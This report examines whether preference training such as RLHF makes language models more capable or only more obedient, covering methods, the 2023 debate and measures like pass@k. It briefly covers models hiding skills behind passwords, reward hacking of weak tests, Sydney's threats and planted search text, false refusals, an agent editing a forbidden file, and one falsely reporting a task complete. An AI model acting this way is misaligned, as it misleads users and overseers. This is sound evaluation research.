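# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models more capable, or only more obedient?

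## What preference training is, and the dispute over what it adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare the model's answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained further with those predictions as its reward. Researchers at OpenAI began work on the method in 2017 and finished a first version for language models in 2019. It became famous with ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Most descriptions present RLHF as the step that makes a model polite and compliant. Whether it also makes the model better at anything is harder to say and depends a good deal on what the model could do beforehand.

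### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model on an enormous amount of writing so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

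This procedure does not specifically train a model to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may output the next question of a pub quiz, four multiple-choice options, or a forum user's complaint that people should look things up. These are all good predictions, because text on the internet continues in these ways.

The base model usually still has the knowledge. If the prompt puts "Q:" before the question about Australia's capital and "A:" after it, with a couple of solved examples above, the model will probably produce "Canberra". Many other tasks can also be written as text to complete. A sentence that begins "'How are you' in French is" prompts a translation, and the same approach works for summaries, code and arithmetic. People who used base models therefore wrote prompts whose natural continuation was the output they wanted. A training stage that removes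 the need for such prompts will raise a model's scores without teaching it any new facts, which is why the effects of post-training (all the training that comes after the base model) are so hard to interpret.

### The procedure, step by step

Standard RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers to prompts, and the model trains on these just as it trained on web text, by predicting the next token. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI models that set the pattern, used examples for about 13,000 prompts. After SFT, the model answers when someone asks it a question. But SFT is limited because it teaches by imitation. The examples show good answers and never mark a bad one as bad, and the people writing them can only demonstrate what they are able to write.

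Next the developers collect comparisons. They sample several answers to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model, and raters rank them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. Judging is also easier than writing, and plenty of people can tell which of two poems is better even if they could write neither. The judgements are noisy, though, with two of OpenAI's raters agreeing on roughly 73% of pairs.

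The developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Since raters disagree, the reward model has to predict probabilities of a choice, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.31 when the reward model gave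 the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and 1.31 when it gave that choice 27%.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it does not mean that the answer is correct. Correctness affects the reward only to the extent that raters noticed it and cared about it.

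The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes answers that scored better than expected more probable and answers that scored worse less probable, in small steps. No person reads these answers, so the process can run through far more of them than raters could ever judge. The quantity that training maximises is

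$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi$ is the model in training (the "policy"), and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the spread of probabilities it gives to possible answers to $x$. The left-hand term is just the average reward. In the other term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has drifted from that copy: the average, over answers the new model writes, of $\log\,(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become a hundred times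 likelier than it was at the start costs 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points of reward.

Training penalises drift from the original model because the reward model is only a fitted estimate of what raters like, and it is reliable only near the sort of answers they saw. If the language model is optimised hard enough against it, it produces outputs that score very well but that nobody wants. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes an over-optimised model that turned every prompt into a wedding party. Without a penalty, that is a valid solution to the problem as the developers had posed it.

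In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers measured how reward rises as a model drifts from its starting point. Reward rose roughly with the square root of the drift, measured as KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. They also collected new comparisons from raters and updated both the language model and the reward model about once a week, which keeps the reward model trained on answers like the ones it has to score.

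### Two neighbouring methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons but no separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, which lets the reward be written in terms of the model's own probabilities. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward of an answer is $\beta \log\,(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$. Substituting this expression for $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula makes it possible to train the language model directly on the comparisons. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. DPO takes less compute than PPO and is easier to get working. In its basic form, however, it learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, whereas RLHF draws new answers from the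 model as it changes.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a program that checks the model's output, for example by running code against tests or comparing a final number with the known solution. Flattery doesn't increase the reward, though a model can still exploit a weak test. The method works only where a program can check the result, as it often can in mathematics and code, so it doesn't cover most of what people ask an assistant for.

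Developers now combine these methods. In late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published a complete recipe, Tülu 3, that used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning of its January 2025 model, R1, mainly on checked results, and used reward models fitted to preferences in a final round for general helpfulness and harmlessness. In both, preference training is one stage among several, and much of the training in mathematics relies on checked results. The largest commercial laboratories do not publish how much of each method they use. A high score from a current model is therefore no evidence for RLHF in particular, unless someone has compared versions of the model that differ only in that stage.

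### The 2023 dispute

The question of what RLHF adds became pressing in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, in an argument over whether RLHF research was to blame for speeding up AI development. Paul Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 to make AI systems safer. Some people who shared that goal thought the work had backfired, because it made language models into better products and so sped up the race to build stronger ones. Christiano defended his choice to work on it in a post called *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

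Part of his defence was that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Imitation learning worked nearly as well, he wrote, and a handful of cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He also wrote that RLHF did not appear to increase the kinds of capability relevant to risk, and that it had its effect by making systems more useful.

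One commenter found this baffling. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and that ChatGPT had just set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of that to RLHF.

Christiano replied that this was the wrong pair of models to compare. OpenAI had improved its underlying models considerably between GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 series behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also a conversational product that ordinary users could access far more easily than an interface for programmers, and the public had not noticed how good the models had already become. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He considered it fairer to compare two models that OpenAI sold to developers: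 text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He had seen head-to-head results for these two suggesting "real but modest effects". A user who ran both on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, likewise found the RLHF model a bit better.

This is a much better comparison, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences. According to OpenAI's index of its models, text-davinci-002 was trained on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored seven out of seven. Human judgement of outputs had therefore already shaped the "supervised" model. The step to text-davinci-003 adds a reward model and reinforcement learning against it, so the comparison concerns those methods rather than the use of preferences in general. OpenAI also noted that it generally used the best data available at the time of training, so the two models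 may have been trained on different data. A modest difference between them is compatible with a large effect of human judgement that was mostly present in text-davinci-002 already. It is equally compatible with a small effect of RLHF plus some better data.

People have also mistaken models trained without RLHF for models trained with it. A widely read post attributed the strangely uniform answers of text-davinci-002 to RLHF, which was never used to train that model.

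Besides citing ChatGPT's popularity, the commenter argued that good dialogues are laborious to write and that RLHF gives developers finer control, especially in preventing a model from saying things it shouldn't. Such statements, he said, had caused earlier chatbots to fail. A reply agreed that supervised fine-tuning is the worse method but attributed those failures to much weaker underlying models. Someone else suggested, as a compromise, that the two methods may differ little in how often they produce good answers but a lot in how often they produce awful ones. If so, the difference would barely show up in a benchmark that averages over ordinary questions, but it would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a product.

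A few weeks later, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, which users came to know as Sydney and which threatened and berated some of them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The commenter took this as support, because the next-best technique had produced something close to unsellable. But this was only a guess, and Sydney also repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. To steer Sydney, users also planted text in the live search results it read. The episode shows something about how a model behaves under provocation, but very little about whether RLHF makes a model more capable.

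Much of this dispute was about money and timing, which this report does not need to settle. The underlying disagreement was about ability, and neither side had the evidence to resolve it. The broader claim is that preference training makes a model succeed more often at tasks with a definite right outcome, by more than learning to answer when asked would explain. Anthropic had already reported something similar in its 2022 paper, with better results after RLHF on almost all of its language benchmarks. Christiano accepts that there could be a gain but predicts that good imitation would capture most of it.

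The narrower claim is that preference training helps especially on tasks with many steps. The same comment thread contains hints of this. One participant who had been experimenting with GPT-3 thought the major shift in ChatGPT was its longer memory and coherence, though he doubted that RLHF was the cause. Another pointed out that ChatGPT seemed to have a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A third argued that RLHF focuses a model on behaving like an agent with goals. Someone replied that this was too vague to be much use, and that any method of getting useful work out of a model would do the same.

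Preference training could plausibly make a model more capable by teaching it to recover from its mistakes. Example answers mostly show work going well, so they rarely show a model how to continue after an error partway through a task. Training on the model's own outputs, including its failures, could teach it to do so. However, raters in ordinary RLHF judge single replies and don't follow long tasks to the end, so it is not obvious how a reward fitted to their choices could teach a model to finish such tasks.

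## Obedience, usable ability and new ability

People who argued in 2023 about whether RLHF made models better meant different things by "better". A model might become more obedient, meaning that it more reliably attempts what the user asked, within the limits the user set. It might gain usable ability, meaning that it succeeds more often on a single attempt with ordinary prompting. Or it might widen its reach, which is the set of problems it can solve at least once in a large but reasonable number of attempts. A wider reach is probably the closest of these to what people mean by a new ability.

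Training can change one of these without changing the others, or raise one while lowering another, so a single benchmark score isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Measuring obedience

The cleanest tests of obedience give instructions that a program can check the response against. The best known is IFEval, introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one of 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, or ending with an exact phrase.

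A response that follows two out of three instructions counts as a failure if the score is per prompt, and as two successes if the score is per instruction. In late 2023, GPT-4 followed about 84% of the instructions but complied fully with only 77% of the prompts. Those figures use strict checking, which can fail a response over trivial formatting. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" fails if it puts the sentence in bold, because the asterisks break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which also accepts a response if it passes after the program strips the formatting or drops the first or last line. The loose score accepts some responses that did break an instruction. For example, an answer slightly over the word limit may pass once its first line is dropped.

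According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which extends the approach to models that take images, later tests such as FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench use more varied instructions and combine more of them. The paper also cites work that trains models specifically to follow such instructions, some with preference optimization and some with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that training on human preferences made the model obedient.

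IFEval, too, measures both obedience and ability. A model that tries to stay under a word limit but miscounts gets the same mark as one that ignores the limit. The test also covers only a small part of obedience, since a word count can't show whether a model obeyed an instruction not to touch certain files.

Still, training that improves a model's answers doesn't always improve its compliance, as measured by IFEval. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of choosing a smaller, better set of examples for instruction tuning. The selected examples improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full set did best on IFEval. The experiment varied the choice of training examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

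### Measuring usable ability

The measure here is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. One failure on one problem is weak evidence about a model's ability, because it may come from ambiguous wording, an unlucky sample, or a script that misread the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items.

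Pass@1 has obedience mixed into it, because a model rarely solves a problem that it doesn't attempt. Leaving out accidental successes,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose a model attempts half the questions on a test and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. If training raises the share it attempts to 95% and it still gets 60% of those right, its score rises to 57%. Its usable ability has nearly doubled, entirely because it has become more obedient.

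A model that declines the hardest questions raises its success rate among attempts without getting better at anything. A comparison of two versions therefore has to use questions that both attempted, or at least report both the attempt rate and the success rate among attempts. It also needs a definition of "attempt", which needn't imply that the model has intentions. One practical check is to vary the question. If a model is really multiplying 12 by 7, its answer should change when the 7 becomes an 8 and stay the same when only the wording changes.

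### Measuring reach with pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) set out the standard way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 164 handwritten programming problems with unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right results). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

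The obvious way to measure pass@100 is to draw a hundred samples per problem and see whether any of them works. This gives a noisy estimate, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number of samples, $n$ (they used 200), counted the correct ones, $c$, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

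The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ samples that contain only failures. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct sample, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. If fewer than $k$ samples failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 100%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then all the attempts in any given group of $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the expected fraction of groups with no success is also $(1-p)^k$.

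A simpler formula, $1-(1-p)^k$ with the observed success rate as $p$, gives estimates that are too low on average. In the example with four samples, it gives 44%. The error is small when there are many samples and $k$ is modest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still teaches the 2021 estimator, uses an example with 50 correct samples out of 200, where the two formulas differ by less than half a percentage point for pass@10. The error is much larger for hard problems and large $k$. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its true pass@100 is 63%, but the simple formula applied to a hundred samples gives 47% on average.

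### An example with two problems

A hypothetical test has one algebra problem and one geometry problem. Before training, a model solves the algebra problem on 4% of attempts and the geometry problem on 1%. Training raises the algebra success rate to 40% and lowers the geometry rate to zero.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before training | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| pass@1 after training | 40% | 0% | 20% |
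| pass@100 before training | 98% | 63% | 81% |
| pass@100 after training | nearly 100% | 0% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does eight times as well as the untrained model. The untrained model overtakes it at 32 attempts and leads by about 31 points at a hundred. The trained model therefore has more usable ability but less reach, meaning what it can solve given many attempts. This is why pass@k at large k became central to the argument over whether post-training merely amplifies what a base model could already do.

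Pass@100 has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged. Calculating it from the average success rate of 2.5% would give 92% before training, which is wrong because a hundred attempts are about enough for the algebra problem but too few for the geometry problem.

The zero may also be misleading. A model that fails 200 times out of 200 could still have a success rate of 1.5%, since at that rate it would fail every time in about one of twenty such tests. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts they could produce nearly anything. A claim about what is within a model's reach therefore needs to specify the number of attempts.

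Guessing also raises pass@k when k is large. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random answers achieve a pass@16 of 99%. Pass@k is informative about reach only if a wrong method is unlikely to produce the right answer by chance. This is usually true of long programs with good tests, but often not of questions with short answers.

The ability to solve a problem in one of many attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct attempt. A version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the answer was selected by unit tests, but only 44.5% when it was selected by highest average log-probability per token. Results on arithmetic word problems are similar. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues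 (2024) reported that a small model after SFT scored 41% with a single attempt. With 96 attempts, it scored 47% by majority vote, 54% when another model chose among them, and 72% when the answer key did.

### Measuring reach with light fine-tuning

Repeated sampling misses abilities that a model has but almost never displays. The alternative is to fine-tune the model briefly on the task and see whether it then succeeds. Chen and colleagues define a model as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than its original training used, can make it perform the task. The prompting or fine-tuning must draw on something already in the model rather than add it.

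Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested how well fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities. They trained models to display certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skills without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover a skill fully. Fine-tuning on one locked skill could also recover others, even those behind a different password, which is hard to explain if the demonstrations were teaching each skill from scratch. They warn that the method may fail when good demonstrations are unavailable, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating.

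The weak point is the word "light". A latent ability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, and scores may rise with more data in both cases, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out. They propose measuring how much the model had to learn:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

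Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. The sum is the total excess loss during training. Suppose the loss starts at 5 bits per example and ends at 1. If it drops to 1 after ten examples, the total is 40 bits. If it declines steadily over ten thousand examples, the total is about 20,000 bits, and it is much harder to argue that the model had the ability all along. Some of the early loss may only reflect unfamiliarity with the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from acquiring the ability. The measure doesn't supply a cut-off, though.

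*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that, with access to a given model, reaches a target score on a task. Strong performance often required a program of megabytes to gigabytes after pre-training alone, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. Whether the pre-trained model already had the ability therefore depends on how long a program can be and still count as light help. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the reduction came from preference training.

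### Hard cases

The base model that answers a question about Australia's capital with another quiz question fails at obedience and, on bare questions, at usable ability, but it is capable of giving the answer. Codex, which had no preference training, had a less obvious form of the same problem. Chen and colleagues showed it three solved problems before each new one, with either correct or subtly buggy solutions. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Larger models were better both at programming and at continuing bad code with more bad code. An instruction to write correct code despite the earlier bugs helped only a little.

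When a chat model says it can't read a table that it can read, it has failed to attempt the task, so its answer is poor evidence about its ability. If it replies this way on all hundred attempts, its pass@100 is zero, even though fine-tuning on a few demonstrations might restore the skill at once. In that case, fine-tuning is better evidence of ability than pass@100. Distinguishing false refusals from inability is especially important in agent tests, where a single false refusal can end a long task.

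A model can also follow every formatting rule and still be wrong. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the name, location and year given in under 487 words. The scoring program checks only the length, so "John Gamgee, London, 1876" and "Napoleon, Paris, 1802" would both pass. Both answers count as obedient on this test, and distinguishing them would require checking the facts.

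The reverse case is a model that succeeds by ignoring an instruction. Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program without changing its configuration file, and the model fixes it by editing that file. All the tests pass, so the fix counts as a success under pass@1. If the restriction was part of the task, the model has not shown that it can do the task. It makes sense to score the work twice, once on the outcome alone and once counting only successes that respected the restrictions. Otherwise, training that stops a model from taking forbidden shortcuts will appear to reduce its ability.

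### How much help to give the base model

Comparing a base model with its trained version on questions alone mostly measures whether each model answers questions at all. A fair comparison therefore gives the base model a few worked examples before the question. The most informative approach is to test both models with and without examples. Suppose the base model scores 10% without examples and 55% with them, while the trained model scores 60% and 62%. Examples shrink the gap from 50 points to 7, so they give the base model most of the improvement that training appeared to add.

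Giving both models the same prompt can be unfair if it suits one better than the other. So can using the same temperature, the setting that controls how varied the samples are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Each model should get settings that suit it, with similar effort spent on finding them.

People disagree about whether success with worked examples counts as the model's own ability. One argument for counting it is that examples about other questions don't contain the answer to this one, so the answer must have come from the model. The definition of "capable" in the Codex work includes such success. But worked examples can demonstrate a method as well as a format, such as how to break a problem into steps, and someone who already understood the method had to write them. Without a limit on how much help is allowed,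 a prompt could even include the answer.

Evaluators could report scores with and without help separately. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, gives one score for unaided performance and another for performance when the researchers supply correct results for the earlier steps that a task depends on. Those results give a model more help than worked examples do, but scores with worked examples could be reported separately in the same way. Eli and Joel, in an undated and admittedly rough analysis for SaferAI's work on AI risk assessment, attribute gains from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning to the system that developers build on a base model. They measure each addition by how many times more training compute the model would have needed to do equally well without it.

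Tests of usable ability should probably leave out help that an ordinary user wouldn't provide. Reach is what the model could do under good conditions, so tests of it should allow worked examples, as long as the researchers report them. The choice of how much help to give matters much less when a study compares a model after SFT with the same model after SFT and RLHF, because both will answer a question without examples. That comparison also isolates the effect of the preference stage.

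## What it means to be coherent over many steps

People who think preference training helps with long tasks often say it makes models more coherent. "Coherent" has at least four meanings, and a model can do well by one of them and very badly by another.

### Four meanings of coherence

A model is coherent over many steps if it keeps to one goal through a long series of actions that depend on earlier ones, keeps its facts consistent, and notices and repairs its errors. The dispute over long tasks is about this kind of coherence. A model can lack it and still be coherent in any of three other senses. Its sentences may connect logically and develop a point, its repeated answers may agree with each other, or its preferences may all fit a single goal, which is the sense used in decision theory.

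An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the program that lets it act repeatedly through tools and see the results. Suppose an agent has to move a shop's records to a new database. It skips one table early on, then writes a clear, well-organised report saying the migration is complete. The report is coherent even though the task isn't done. If the agent skips the same table on all ten attempts, the attempts are consistent, but none of them completes the task. Ten successful attempts might each move the tables in a different order.

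Preferences fit a single goal if one utility function, a scale that scores outcomes, could account for all of them. Circular preferences fail this test. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pence poorer. A model could rank every outcome without circular preferences and still be too unreliable to finish a ten-step task. Another model could finish every long task users set, booking a flight for one and cancelling a flight for another, without having a goal of its own. The test is weak without limits on the utility function, because a complicated enough function fits almost any behaviour.

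### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before. The whole task then succeeds with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ gives the length of task that the model completes at that rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | 20-step task succeeds | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
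|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 98% | 67% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When $p$ is close to 1, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. The RLHF model that did only a bit better on trivia questions in 2023 could still have been much better at long tasks. The formula also implies that a jump in agent scores from 12% to 67% need not mean a new ability, because slightly steadier performance of steps the model could already do would be enough to produce it.

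The formula assumes that one error ruins the task. If the model repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the effective success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

If $p$ is 0.90 and the model repairs four errors in five, $p'$ is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.98. The model still makes an error on one step in ten, but it gets as far as a model that makes one on every fiftieth step on average and never recovers. Training could therefore let a model complete longer tasks without making its first tries more accurate. This assumes that repairs take no extra steps and that the damage is reversible, which it isn't when, for example, an agent emails the wrong customer.

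Checking one's work can also do harm. If a check makes a correct step wrong with probability $q$, the effective rate is $p(1-q) + (1-p)r$, and the more accurate the model already is, the smaller $q$ must be for checking to help.

The weakest assumption is that steps are independent. One reason they aren't is that tasks differ in difficulty, which makes long tasks succeed more often than the average step success rate predicts. If half of all tasks have steps that always succeed and half have steps that succeed 80% of the time, the average step success rate is 90%. Independence would then predict that 12% of 20-step tasks succeed, but 51% do.

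Within a single task, models often do worse on a series of dependent steps than they would if their errors were independent. *h1* (2025) tested a model on chains of grade-school maths problems. The model solved 82.8% of single problems, so independent errors would have given 68.5% on chains of two and 56.8% on chains of three. It actually solved 35.1% and 20.1%. If it still got the first problem right 83% of the time, it got the second right in only about 42% of those cases. Carrying a result forward seems to be a separate skill that training can improve. Reinforcement learning on chains of up to three problems, rather than on human preferences, raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%.

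### Long execution with the plan supplied

When an agent fails a long task, it may have lacked some knowledge, chosen a bad plan, or carried out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only the third kind of failure was possible. They gave models a dictionary in which a hundred common five-letter words each stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total, without writing out any reasoning. They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and ran each model on the task a hundred times.

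All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its success rate per turn were constant, it would have to be about 95% or lower to produce that result, which is clearly below its first-turn accuracy. The same kinds of models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The errors came from doing both while keeping a running total.

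Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't make later turns count as failures. Accuracy per turn still fell. To find out why, they rewrote the history in the model's context so that a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect when the history was entirely correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors increased.

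Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Making the models larger fixed the decline caused by long context, but not self-conditioning. Similarly, larger Codex models were more inclined to continue buggy code with more bugs. Both results make sense because the models' original training rewards likely continuations, and a transcript full of wrong totals probably continues with another wrong total.

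The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have turned the models away from continuing the context and towards getting the task right. Alternatively, they suggest, the models may have attended less to earlier turns, since the scaffold removed their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

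The experiment can't settle this because it turned thinking on and off in the same trained Qwen3 models, so the versions that showed self-conditioning had been through the same reinforcement learning as those that didn't. At the least, such training doesn't prevent the problem when the model answers without thinking first. Gemma 3 did better in another test after the researchers deleted all but the most recent turns, which gives some support to the attention explanation. Deleting older turns suits a running total, where the model needs only the latest figure, but an agent repairing a large program may need something it read an hour ago.

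Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions that models could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six without it, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, managed more than a hundred. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet came next with 432. The DeepSeek models differ in training as well as in whether they reason before answering, and R1's reasoning comes mainly from training on checked results. The study doesn't compare a base model with a preference-trained version, so it can't show how RLHF affects long execution.

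Keeping a running total is also far simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues therefore read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept building on their own mistakes. They found something like self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world). These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step of a real task went wrong.

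### How often models repair their errors

The repair formula shows how valuable recovery would be, but models have a poor record of fixing their mistakes when nothing external points them out. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a comparison of three older models. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its own errors. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes but deeper ones, which they are less likely to catch on a second look.

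A repair rate of 16.7% would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by only about a fifth, while repairing four errors in five would make them five times as long. If the model gets 94% of its steps right, a check that turns just over 1% of those correct steps into errors cancels the smaller gain. This may be why asking models to review their own reasoning sometimes makes their results worse. Sinha and colleagues had similar trouble when they told models to recheck the running total at every turn. Gemma 3 did better at first, but ran out of context sooner because the checks used so much of it. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

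Agents have an advantage here because they often get signs that something is wrong, such as a failed command or a test that no longer passes. Even so, *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, made errors in 79% of its attempts on one benchmark of long tool use and 96% on another, with only limited recovery. A stronger model judged every step and whether the agent later recovered from each error. These figures describe a finished model and depend on the judge being right about what counts as an error.

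An agent can also complete most of a task and still fail. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) tested models that control a body in a physical or simulated space, on episodes with at most ten subtasks and on longer ones. On the longer episodes, several models still completed a fairly large share of the subtasks but reached the final goal much less often. A score that gives credit for partial progress would make these models look more coherent than their completed tasks suggest. Reporting both measures is useful because a model that reliably stops just short of the goal may need only a small improvement.

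### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Agreement across attempts is easier to measure than multi-step coherence, and it has its own literature. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or at random. They ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

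Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and close to 1 if nearly all of its error is scatter.

Researchers recorded which unit tests the model's code passed in each run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. If the code passes a given test in a fraction $m$ of the runs, the error is $1-m$, the squared bias is $(1-m)^2$, and the variance is $m(1-m)$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which here equals the pass rate, $m$. It is 0.9 for a test that the code passes 90% of the time and zero for a test that it never passes.

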